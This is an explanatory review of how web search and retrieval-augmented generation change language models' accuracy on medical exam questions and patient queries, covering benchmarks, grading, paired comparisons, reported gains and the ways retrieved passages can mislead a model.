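# Web search and the accuracy of language models on clinical questions: how large the gains are and where they come from

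## What happens when a language model searches the web for a clinical answer?

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a vast body of text and uses them to generate answers. People increasingly ask these models medical questions. About one third of adults in the United States use AI tools for health information or advice, according to *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026). Some systems answer only from what they learned in training, while others query a search engine and read the results first. Searching often helps, but the retrieved text can also lead a model to answer incorrectly when it would otherwise have been right.

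### Stored knowledge and why it dates

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. The model's stored knowledge is what it can later recall without looking anything up. The developer then freezes the parameters and releases the model, so its stored knowledge does not include later drug approvals and guideline revisions.

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as clinical guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the date where a model's training text ended. They turned 721 differences between old and current editions of guidelines into multiple-choice questions. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong options and "I don't know". OpenAI's GPT-5 chose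 the current recommendation 70.69% of the time and the outdated one 15.05%. Guan and colleagues suggest that training text repeats older recommendations more often because they have had years to accumulate citations. If that is right, a model can be out of date even about a guideline that appeared before its training finished.

*Facts Fade Fast* (2025) studies the same problem using 512 medical questions whose accepted answers have changed. It scores each model against both the old and the new answers, and treats the gap between the two scores as a sign of how outdated the model's memory is. Meta's Llama 3.3 did best on this measure, scoring only 7.4 points higher against the new answers than against the old.

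### One question, answered three ways

Suppose a doctor wants to know which drug to add for a 62-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and moderate kidney disease who already takes metformin. In this example, the guideline listed drug A first for many years, but a revision eight months ago moved drug B to the top for patients with her level of kidney function.

In a closed-book test the model gets only the question. It may answer A because years of text favour A. It may also have learned the revision but fail to connect it with her kidney function, which is a failure of reasoning. The doctor can't tell these two errors apart and has no document to check.

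Retrieval means finding documents or passages outside the model and placing them in its input. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the passages usually come from a fixed collection assembled beforehand. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, surveyed 35 medical RAG studies and built a typical pipeline. Their collection held 23.9 million articles from PubMed (the main index of biomedical literature), 18 textbooks, the clinical reference StatPearls, Wikipedia and 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines. A component called a retriever scores every passage for similarity to the question, and the pipeline adds the 16 highest-scoring passages to the model's input before the model answers.

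For the woman with diabetes, this pipeline fails before the model starts writing if nobody has added the revised guideline to the collection. It can also fail at the ranking step, because a passage may resemble the question but lack the fact that settles it. When Kim and colleagues ran a query about whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the smaller of their two models used that material in its reply. A model can also misuse a passage that looks relevant. In another of their cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o named 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, which matched the dose in a study it cited, but the study had not addressed dose safety.

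A web search tool lets the model query a search engine and open pages, replacing the fixed collection with the live web. The material can include pages published the same day, and nobody has vetted it in advance. A deep research agent is a model that uses such tools over many turns. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as a cycle in which the model reasons over what it has gathered, takes an action such as a search, and adds the result to its record.

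For the invented question, the agent might start by searching for "type 2 diabetes kidney disease add-on to metformin guideline". The search engine returns a ranked list of web addresses, each with a snippet of text. The agent opens a few and extracts what seems relevant. Suppose it finds the revision, which puts drug B first only below a certain level of kidney function. It then searches for that threshold, compares it with the patient's level and answers. The number of turns varies a good deal. Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available agent that Wang and colleagues studied, averaged 6.6 turns per question on a set of American licensing-exam questions and 15.9 on a set from Indian entrance exams.

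Every one of these steps offers a way to go wrong:

- **The query** can carry a mistaken hunch. In one paediatric case, Kim and colleagues let a model's initial reasoning serve as the search query. The reasoning favoured parvovirus B19, and the search never turned up evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection.
- **The snippets** may point to the superseded guideline if the old page ranks above the new one, and a model that answers from snippets alone will not find the date further down the page.
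- **The pages** may be forum threads or marketing. During a test they may also contain the test question with its answer.
- **The reasoning** can misapply a correct source, for example by overlooking the kidney threshold.
- **The decision to stop** can come a search too early.

Some designs always search, while others let the model decide. In conventional RAG, the kind Kim and colleagues tested, every question triggers retrieval. A model with a search tool can often answer without searching, and because nothing marks the outdated information in its memory as outdated, it may skip a search when it needs one. Optional search also makes scores harder to interpret, because the "with search" result includes questions the model answered without searching. If a model searches on 40 of 100 questions and gets 4 more of them right than it would have without search, with its other answers unchanged,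 its accuracy rises by 4 percentage points overall but by 10 points on the questions where it searched.

### Where the test questions come from

Researchers measure a model's accuracy with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. Most medical benchmarks are based on exams. Where the questions come from matters more when a model can search the web, because it determines whether the model can find the answers online.

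The standard example is MedQA, a set of real and mock questions from medical licensing exams, all freely accessible online, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) gathered in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*. The English part follows the United States licensing exam. One question describes a 27-year-old man with painful urination after unprotected sex on holiday, white cells in his urine and a negative urine culture, and the examinee must pick *Chlamydia trachomatis* from four options. Two doctors checked a sample of 100 such questions against 18 standard textbooks and found enough evidence to answer 88. Much of this exam therefore tests settled knowledge, which probably appears many times in a large model's training data.

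*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022), the Indian counterpart, combines questions from two postgraduate entrance exams with mock tests from open websites and books. The questions average about 13 words, and many ask for a single fact. The general-knowledge test MMLU covers 57 subjects, and medical studies typically use six of them, such as anatomy and professional medicine. Students collected its questions by hand from free online sources, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020).

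*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes its questions from research articles that have a question for a title, such as whether statins before heart surgery reduce atrial fibrillation. The model reads the article's abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. *SEMA-RAG* (Huang, Chen and Cheng, 2026) uses a variant that withholds the whole abstract, so the system must find the evidence itself. The source article is in PubMed with its conclusion, where a search could find it.

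Two newer question sets aim to be harder and less exposed. *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) draws on American licensing exams and 17 specialty board exams. Because these sources were public, the team had language models reword the questions and add wrong options, and licensed physicians then reviewed the result. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues commissioned original questions from subject experts, rejected any that leading models could already answer, and required that a quick internet search not be enough to answer them. About a tenth of the text-only questions concern biology or medicine, according to *ReThinker* (2026). Phan and colleagues kept a private test set but published the 2,500 main questions, so original wording protects those only until copies spread.

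Published cases are closer to clinical practice. In the journal JAMA's Clinical Challenge feature, doctors describe a difficult real case and ask for the diagnosis or the next step. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, collected 1,524 of these cases published from July 2013 to October 2023, each with its published explanation. They also collected 308 exam-style questions that Medbullets, a study site, had linked from its X account.

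| Benchmark | Usual test questions | Answer format | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US) | 1,273 | four options | 25% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | four options | 25% |
| MMLU, medical part | 1,089 | four options | 25% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | yes, no or maybe | 33%; about 55% by always answering yes |
| MedXpertQA, text | 2,450 | ten options | 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and medicine | about 220 text-only | mostly short exact answers | near zero |
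| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 1,524 | four options | 25% |

### Grading the answers

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, found correct answers to multiple-choice questions marked wrong because the model had ignored the required format. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when prompted for a concise answer. Warner and colleagues wrote a more lenient grader that accepts the letter, the text of the option or both. If search makes a model's replies longer and less strictly formatted, a strict grader could distort a comparison of accuracy with and without search, because some of the measured change would come from formatting.

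Free-text answers have to be graded on their content. Kim and colleagues took 100 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online consultation platform. For each question, clinicians had already listed the "must-have" statements, the facts an adequate answer needs to include. Medical residents and fellows then judged whether each statement in a model's answer was factual and how many must-haves the answer covered. The graders agreed fairly well on coverage (0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less well on factuality (0.51), so small differences in factuality should be treated with some caution.

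HealthBench, a set of 5,000 simulated health conversations from OpenAI, applies the same idea on a larger scale: physicians wrote the grading criteria, and a language model checks each answer against them. Warner and colleagues also used model judges for most of their open-ended tests, usually two per test to reduce the effect of either one's bias. They noticed that some judges had enough medical knowledge to correct a poor reference answer, which helps when the reference is wrong but means the judge is not grading strictly against it. Patients like the woman in the invented case are also much rarer in benchmarks than in practice. Rajkomar and colleagues classified 18,707 questions from six consumer health benchmarks, including HealthBench, and found that 5.5% concerned the management of chronic disease, compared with 39% of visits to doctors' offices. Diabetes appeared in 1.3% of the questions.

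### Percentage points and paired runs

Researchers usually report the effect of search in percentage points. A model that goes from 70% to 74% correct has gained 4 points. The same change is also a 6% improvement (4 divided by 70) or a 13% cut in errors (4 divided by the 30 points it used to miss), so the choice of measure affects how impressive it sounds. The starting score also limits the possible gain. Zuo and colleagues cite a score of 96% on MedQA for OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, and search cannot add more than 4 points to that.

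The two conditions also have to run on the same questions. Suppose a model answers 500 questions closed-book and gets 350 right, then answers the same 500 with search and gets 370. Matching the runs question by question might show that search rescued 40 of the 150 misses and spoiled 20 of the 350 correct answers. The rescue rate is then 40/150, or 27%, and the harm rate is 20/350, or 6%. If $a$ is closed-book accuracy, $r$ the rescue rate and $h$ the harm rate, the gain is

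$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h = 0.30 \times 0.267 - 0.70 \times 0.057 \approx 0.04$$

or 4 points. Two runs on different questions would give the 4 points and hide both rates.

Separate question sets would also make the 4-point gain hard to trust, because one set of 500 questions may be easier than another. The 95% margin of error would be about 5.6 points either way, so the gain could be due to chance. Using the same set reduces the margin to about 3 points, because only the 60 questions whose outcome changed add noise. Kim and colleagues therefore gave every model the same sampled questions in every condition and used statistical tests designed for paired results.

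Scores from separate papers rarely meet this standard, even when the benchmark has the same name. Wang and colleagues, for instance, dropped the shortest half of the MedMCQA and MMLU questions because short questions tend to need only recall. Their agent's score with search on those sets is therefore not comparable to another team's closed-book score on the full versions.

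## How much does search change scores on medical exam questions?

Wang and colleagues ran Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six medical question sets, once with its search tool off and once with it on. Search raised the score on all six, by 2 to 15 points.

| Question set | Questions | Search off | Search on | Gain in points | Share of misses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 89.00% | 91.28% | 2.3 | 21% |
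| MedMCQA, longer half | 2,089 | 72.47% | 87.34% | 14.9 | 54% |
| MMLU medical, longer half | 544 | 91.96% | 94.86% | 2.9 | 36% |
| MedXpertQA, text | 2,450 | 28.45% | 40.61% | 12.2 | 17% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 15.44% | 24.83% | 9.4 | 11% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 73.15% | 76.17% | 3.0 | 11% |

The last column is the cut in errors. It can't exceed the rescue rate, because it also subtracts the answers that search spoiled.

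Some gains in the table are more reliable than others. Search adds about 300 correct answers each on MedMCQA and MedXpertQA. It adds only 14 on Humanity's Last Exam and 9 on Medbullets, and a second run could easily shrink or erase those gains. Part of the gain also comes from web pages that contain both the test question and its answer, most often on MedMCQA.

The search-off run is needed to separate the effect of search from the effect of training. Tongyi Deep Research's developers took Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general Alibaba model, and trained it further to work as a search agent. Even with search off, this training raised the model's MedQA score from 83.58% to 89.00%. With search on, the agent scored 7.7 points higher than the original model on MedQA, but only 2.3 of those points came from search. On MedMCQA, most of the gain came from search, which added 14.9 points, while training added 2.2.

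Another team's test of the same agent supports only part of this. *DEEPMED* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Tongyi Deep Research, using search, with a reasoning version of its base model. The agent scored higher on the two hard sets, with 35.4% against 26.4% on MedXpertQA and 28.2% against 14.8% on 149 medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The two were level on MedQA (87.9% against 88.1%). On MedMCQA the agent led by 2 points, compared with 17 in the table's source. Wang and colleagues dropped short questions, which must explain some of that difference, and different search set-ups may explain more. Both studies found gains on hard questions, but the 15 points on MedMCQA should not be treated as a general figure.

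Wang and colleagues also tested two commercial agents on the first 100 MedQA questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research got 97 right without search and 99 with it, and Step Deep Research went from 92 to 93. Differences this small could be due to chance.

### Handing web pages to a model

A simpler design searches for every question instead of letting the model choose when to search. In *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering*, Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2026) used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to write ten search queries for each question. They sent the queries to a commercial web search service and gave ten of the retrieved documents to nine open models with 8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the "8B" or "72B" in a model's name). All nine improved on MedQA, and eight improved on MedMCQA.

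| Model | MedQA, without and with web text | MedMCQA, without and with web text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.2 → 64.3 (+8.2) | 55.1 → 64.6 (+9.5) |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4 → 67.7 (+9.3) | 56.4 → 65.5 (+9.1) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56.0 → 61.0 (+5.0) | 51.2 → 54.8 (+3.5) |
| Qwen3-14B | 63.0 → 69.6 (+6.6) | 56.9 → 64.8 (+7.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61.7 → 65.8 (+4.0) | 59.7 → 63.4 (+3.6) |
| MedGemma-27B | 68.0 → 70.5 (+2.5) | 61.9 → 66.9 (+5.1) |
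| Qwen3-32B | 63.8 → 73.3 (+9.5) | 64.8 → 57.0 (−7.8) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.8 → 76.1 (+3.3) | 69.7 → 74.1 (+4.4) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.9 → 74.2 (+3.2) | 66.8 → 72.8 (+6.0) |

On MedQA, the four smallest models gained about 7 points on average and the two largest about 3. Qwen3-32B had the largest gain on MedQA but the only loss on MedMCQA, from 64.8% to 57.0%. Those two MedMCQA scores may have been swapped in the published table. If so, the model's score without search would match that of the smaller Qwen3-14B, as it nearly does on MedQA, and its gain would be similar. The paper's text also describes improvement across all benchmarks and model sizes, which does not fit an 8-point loss. This is only a guess, but it makes the result weak evidence that search harms mid-sized models.

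One reason to discount the small models' gains is that a 70-billion-parameter model wrote their search queries. An 8-billion-parameter model might have found worse pages with its own queries.

The starting scores in the Yeginbergen study are also strangely low. Without documents, Qwen3-14B scores 63.0% on MedQA there, but 82.2% in the tests by Wang, Wang and colleagues. Web text raises the lower score only to 69.6%. The most likely explanation is that one team let the model reason at length before answering and the other did not. If so, the model could have achieved some of the gain from web text by reasoning longer instead.

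The same study separately tested the nine models on 125 questions from Spanish medical residency exams, in six languages. With the questions in English, web text raised the average score from 72.7% to 76.0%. It raised the average from 55.6% to 68.2% in Basque and from 54.4% to 66.9% in Kazakh, even though the supplied documents were in English. The models already had much of the relevant medicine in their stored knowledge, since without web text they scored 17 points higher on the same questions in English than in Basque. The English documents seem to have helped them use that knowledge.

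A fixed collection of medical literature, textbooks and Wikipedia did almost as well as the web for English questions (75.6%), but not for Basque ones (63.8%). The set is so small that each question is worth 0.8 points, so Qwen2.5-72B lost only two questions when it fell from 84.0% to 82.4% in English. Yeginbergen and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for every comparison, which can't be right for differences as small as this one.

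### What older studies measured

*Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) compared search engines and models directly, before search agents were common. It used 150 yes/no questions from the Health Misinformation Track of TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. The questions resemble what a patient might type, such as whether wearing masks prevents COVID-19.

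Across Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, 50% to 70% of the top results gave the right answer. Most of the rest gave no clear answer either way. Of the pages that did give a clear answer, 80% to 90% were right. The better language models answered about 80% of the questions correctly without search.

The researchers then gave five of the models passages from Google's top five results. They reported gains of up to 30% for smaller models. The score of the weakest model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, rose from 36% to more than 70% on the 2021 questions, under a prompt that steered models towards reputable sources. On the 2020 questions, which were all about COVID-19, four of the five models did worse with the passages than without them.

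Each year's set had only 50 questions, so most of these changes could be noise. With the plain prompt, two of roughly 75 comparisons were statistically significant, no more than would be expected by chance. Sorting the questions by the quality of what Google returned gave a more convincing result. The models rarely failed when all three supplied passages were correct, but their accuracy dropped sharply when all three were wrong, especially on the 2020 and 2021 questions.

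*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIRAGE, the standard benchmark for RAG in medicine. MIRAGE combines 7,663 questions from five sets: MedQA, MedMCQA, the medical part of MMLU, PubMedQA without its abstracts, and BioASQ, a set of yes/no questions written from the biomedical literature. In the paper's best-known result, retrieval improved accuracy by up to 18% in relative terms. GPT-3.5 gained the most, rising 11 points on average from 60.7% to 71.6%, close to the 73.4% that GPT-4 scored without retrieval.

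Nearly all of that average came from two of the five sets. On PubMedQA, GPT-3.5 rose from 36% to 67%, and on BioASQ from 74% to 90%. Both sets draw on PubMed articles, which were in the collection the retriever searched. On the three exam sets, GPT-3.5 gained 1.6 to 2.8 points. GPT-4 dropped 1 to 3 points on each exam set, an early case of retrieval lowering a strong model's score. The 18% figure therefore greatly overstates the effect of retrieval on medical exam scores.

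Liu, McCoy and Wright took the next step in 2025 by pooling 20 biomedical studies of RAG in a meta-analysis. They found an odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 1.53. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a model with 60% accuracy has odds of 60/40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.35 multiplies those odds by 1.35. If $p$ is accuracy without retrieval, accuracy with it is

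$$p' = \frac{1.35\,\frac{p}{1-p}}{1 + 1.35\,\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

For the model at 60%, the odds rise from 1.5 to 2.03 and accuracy rises to 66.9%, a gain of about 7 points. For a model at 90%, the same odds ratio raises the odds from 9 to 12.15 and accuracy to 92.4%, a gain of 2.4 points, or about a third as much.

The Tongyi results look less uneven on this scale. Search multiplied the agent's odds of a correct answer by 1.29 on MedQA, close to the pooled figure, although the gain was only 2.3 points. The ratio was 1.17 on Medbullets, 1.72 on MedXpertQA, 1.81 on Humanity's Last Exam and 2.62 on MedMCQA. The pooled figure averages over different models, document collections and kinds of question, so it describes a typical published experiment and does not predict how much a particular system will gain.

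### Agents trained for medical search

Several groups now train models specifically to search for medical answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues at ByteDance and Northeastern University in China built DeepMed, a version of Qwen3-14B that can search the web and open pages. They first trained it on worked examples of searches for 5,437 synthetic questions, each a chain of linked medical facts with the names disguised. They then trained it on 6,304 hard diagnostic questions, rewarding correct answers but reducing the reward when the model took more turns than in its other successful attempts.

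| Question set | Qwen3-14B, no search | DeepMed, with search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical | 12.75% | 26.84% | 14.1 |
| MedXpertQA | 22.40% | 36.14% | 13.7 |
| MedMCQA | 68.18% | 82.60% | 14.4 |
| CMExam (Chinese licensing exam) | 82.79% | 91.19% | 8.4 |
| PubMedQA | 75.40% | 81.80% | 6.4 |
| MedQA | 82.17% | 88.22% | 6.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical part | 74.53% | 79.93% | 5.4 |

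The average gain is 9.8 points, but it doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the two columns differ in training as well as in tools and the experiment has no run of the trained model with search turned off. The developers' intermediate scores suggest that training contributed a good deal. Between the end of the first stage and the end of the second, the tools stayed the same and the score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 19.5% to 26.8%. Some of the training questions also came from the training portion of MedQA, so the model had been trained on questions in the style of one of the tests. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a similar project whose agent searches guidelines, a medical knowledge graph and PubMed, took its training questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA and kept them separate from the test questions. Comparing such an agent with an untrained model would also mix the effects of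 training and search.

The more informative DeepMed experiments vary how much the model searches. Without the penalty for extra turns, the model averaged 14.7 turns per question on MedXpertQA instead of 9.4, and its accuracy was slightly lower (35.5% against 36.1%). Its developers saw it settle on an answer and then keep searching to confirm it, which filled its input with unnecessary material. They added a monitor that stops the search once the answer has stayed the same for a set number of turns, and this raised accuracy on MedMCQA by 2.5 points. They also compared the model's first proposed answer with its final one and found that search corrected wrong answers much more often than it replaced right ones with wrong ones.

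Other developers have found that ordinary medical questions require too little searching from a search agent. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *QuarkMedSearch*, trained a Chinese medical agent on top of Tongyi Deep Research and wanted questions that need several rounds of searching. They began with rare diseases and little-used drugs and linked four to six facts into each question, but leading models could still work out most of the answers from memory or with a minimal search. So the team had an agent add facts from the live web and then check whether a strong Qwen model could still answer without tools. Questions that it could answer were revised again.

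This is a sensible way to make training data. A benchmark built the same way would guarantee a large gain from search, because the selection rule would push the closed-book score towards zero. That gain would reveal little about questions that doctors or patients ask.

### The strongest current models

Most of the models covered so far are small or out of date, and search has much less to correct in the leading models' answers on the standard exams. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve current models on four medical benchmarks without search. The best scored at or above expert level, but they fell well short of it when they had to answer in their own words without seeing the options. Hiding the options also widened the average gap between smaller and larger models from 10.1 to 13.4 points. Multiple-choice exams may therefore understate what search could add, since a model that can pick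 the right answer from four options may not know it without them.

Models have also memorised some exam questions, which raises their scores without search and leaves search less room to improve them. Given only the four answer options, the strongest models could reconstruct the original question about 25% of the time.

For the newest systems, scores with and without tools are easiest to find for Humanity's Last Exam, but they cover the whole exam, not just its medical part. R&D World (2026) collected the figures that developers published up to June 2026. It does not specify which tools each model had, so code execution may account for some of the gains. The figures for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, come from Wang and colleagues and involve web access.

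| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of misses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |

The gain from tools shrinks steadily as the closed-book score rises, but the share of wrong answers that tools remove stays between 13% and 18%. So the better models gain less because they have fewer wrong answers left to fix, not because they are much worse at using what they find. If tools also removed 18% of the wrong answers of a model that scores 97% on MedQA, its score would rise by about half a point, or seven questions out of 1,273. An experiment of that size could not reliably detect the change.

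More recent announcements often omit scores without search. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's September 2026 launch page, lists scores on Humanity's Last Exam with tools of 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but no score without tools for either. It also lists 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Professional, a test of health conversations, but no score with search off. These results can be used to rank the models, but not to measure how much search contributed.

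*PanCanBench* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about pancreatic cancer, with and without web search, and found no significant improvement from search for either model.

Search adds most for small models and for hard or obscure questions, and least where the score without search is already near the top. But gains can differ widely even when the starting scores are similar. Without search, Tongyi Deep Research scored 72.5% on MedMCQA and 73.2% on Medbullets, and search added 14.9 points on MedMCQA but 3.0 on Medbullets. Leaked answers probably explain some of the difference, and the type of question likely explains much of the rest. Many MedMCQA questions test a single fact, which one good page can supply. Medbullets questions describe a patient at length, so the model has to work out which disease to look up before a page about it can help.

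## Why can retrieved evidence lower the accuracy of a strong model?

A strong model has few wrong answers for search to correct and many right ones for search to spoil. With closed-book accuracy $a$, rescue rate $r$ and harm rate $h$, search changes accuracy by $(1-a)r - ah$. That is a gain only when

$$\frac{r}{h} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

At 60% closed-book accuracy, search raises accuracy if the rescue rate is more than 1.5 times the harm rate. The rescue rate has to be more than 9 times the harm rate at 90% accuracy, and more than 24 times at 96%, which is o1-preview's score on MedQA.

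Suppose a search tool rescues 20% of the answers a model would get wrong and spoils 3% of the answers it would get right.

| Closed-book accuracy | Points gained from rescues | Points lost from harm | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8.0 | 1.8 | +6.2 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 2.4 | +1.6 |
| 87% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 2.7 | −0.7 |
| 96% | 0.8 | 2.9 | −2.1 |

The tool is equally good in every row, yet it goes from raising accuracy to lowering it at 87%. In practice the two rates probably change with the model. A strong model's remaining mistakes tend to be on hard questions, where they are harder to correct, but it may also be better at ignoring a bad passage.

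Published rescue and harm rates can be hard to compare because researchers use different denominators. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), a study of how AI agents recover from failures, divides both by the total number of tasks, so the net effect is the rescue rate minus the harm rate. On that definition, the model in the top row has a rescue rate of 8% and a harm rate of 1.8%. The harm rate used here counts only questions the model gets right closed-book, so it is also hard to measure on a small test. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) gave a model saved notes from earlier tasks and found that notes containing the answer did harm in 12.5% of the cases where harm was possible. There were only 16 such cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 36%.

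### Where the evidence gets lost

A Yale-led study by Kim and colleagues, first posted in November 2025 and since revised, gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong between a medical question and an answer based on retrieved passages. They tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on 200 questions, half from patients and half from Medbullets, with and without a typical RAG pipeline. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows then made 80,482 judgements about the passages, the citations and the 800 answers.

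Just under half of those judgements compare passages or answers with the 1,924 must-have statements. The students checked each of the 16 passages retrieved for a question against every must-have for that question, and counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one. The residents and fellows saw all four answers to a question in random order, with the reference lists removed, so they could not easily tell which answers had used retrieval. The weak point is that GPT-4o itself picked the must-haves for the Medbullets questions, from published explanations. A medical student checked a sample of its choices and agreed with 81% of them.

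| Stage | Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Passages that were relevant | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Retrieval | Questions with no relevant passage | 31% | 31% |
| Retrieval | Must-haves found in the passages | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Citation | Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Citation | Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Citation | Must-haves found in the cited passages | 30.6% | 22.1% |
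| Answer | Answers with no factual error, without and with RAG | 68.0% → 62.0% | 39.5% → 38.5% |

The retrieval figures are the same for both models because both received the same passages. On average, about 3.5 of the 16 passages were relevant, leaving the model 12 or 13 to disregard. The relevant share was 15.5% for exam-style questions and 28.1% for patients' questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that the retriever looks for text resembling the question, while the fact that separates one diagnosis from another may be in a passage that doesn't resemble the patient's story. Retrieving more passages found more of the must-have information, but the gains were slow and a larger share of the passages was irrelevant.

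About 11% of GPT-4o's references and 35% of Llama's matched no retrieved passage. The researchers searched for a sample of these unmatched references and could not confirm the existence of 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's.

The study's drop from 68% to 62% should be discounted somewhat, because it amounts to 12 answers out of 200 and a single false statement fails a whole answer. Factuality measured per statement fell by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama, and the graders agreed only moderately on what was factual. On all 308 Medbullets questions, GPT-4o answered two fewer questions correctly with retrieval (71.1% to 70.5%), and Llama answered eleven fewer (49.4% to 45.8%). The evidence that retrieval failed to help GPT-4o is stronger than the evidence that it harmed GPT-4o's accuracy.

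### How a passage does damage

One way retrieval can lower accuracy is by causing a model to leave out facts it could have supplied from stored knowledge. On must-haves for which the retriever found no support, Llama's coverage fell from 46.7% without retrieval to 39.4% with it. GPT-4o lost most on must-haves whose evidence it received but did not cite, where its coverage fell from 63.2% to 58.8%. Where a model received the evidence and cited it, coverage rose by 3.1 points for GPT-4o and 5.2 for Llama. Those gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers sorted the must-haves by what the RAG answer cited, and an answer that includes a fact is more likely to cite a source for it.

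The other kind is factual error. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 94.0% of its statements were factual, compared with 85.3% when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. Examples of such errors are the ibuprofen dose taken from a study that had not looked at safety and the comic-book material in the answer about poison ivy.

A correct passage can also lead to a worse answer. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) describes a maternal-health assistant that runs offline on a device. For a question about itching at night, the retrieved passage correctly recommended contacting a clinic promptly. With this passage in its input, the assistant advised mentioning the itching at the next visit. For a question about why vaccines are needed, retrieval led the assistant to add advice on breastfeeding and medicines, which diluted the point about protection.

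Wording alone can change which passages a model gets. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that answers from 87 guideline documents. Ren asked it about the same pregnant patient twice, once with "severe nausea" and once with "hyperemesis gravidarum", the clinical term for severe nausea and vomiting in pregnancy. The lay wording retrieved a section on management, and the answer listed drugs and tests. Although the collection contained the right page, the clinical term retrieved a definition of the condition and a student exercise, and the answer was only that "an antiemetic will be given".

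Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, tested distraction more directly. They chose 100 PubMedQA questions whose retrieved passages contained the answer, as judged by a language model, then mixed in 20 unrelated documents. The figures below are for passages found by BM25, a standard keyword-matching method.

| Model | Closed-book | Relevant passages | Relevant passages plus 20 unrelated documents |
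|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

Every model ended up 10 to 15 points below its closed-book score, a loss that could be chance for any one model on 100 questions. The effect is clearer for the Llama and Mistral models, which lost 20 to 40 points compared with having the relevant passages alone. But always answering "yes" scores about 55% on the full PubMedQA test, so the closed-book scores were already poor, and the experiment describes five older models that were bad at this task. The two Qwen models did not benefit even from relevant passages, which suggests that finding the evidence was not their main problem.

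Passages that state a wrong answer are more harmful than passages about something else. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) used only questions that a model answered correctly unaided, so its error rate measures the harm done by the retrieved passages. When every passage was wrong, GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer 56.8% of the time and Llama-3.1 did so 56.3% of the time. The models' confidence in their wrong answers also rose with the share of misleading text. In *Contradictions in Context* (2025), a healthcare study of five models, replacing the documents most similar to the question with contradictory ones reduced the overlap in wording between the models' answers and the reference answers by 18.2%. This result carries less weight because overlap in wording is a crude measure of correctness.

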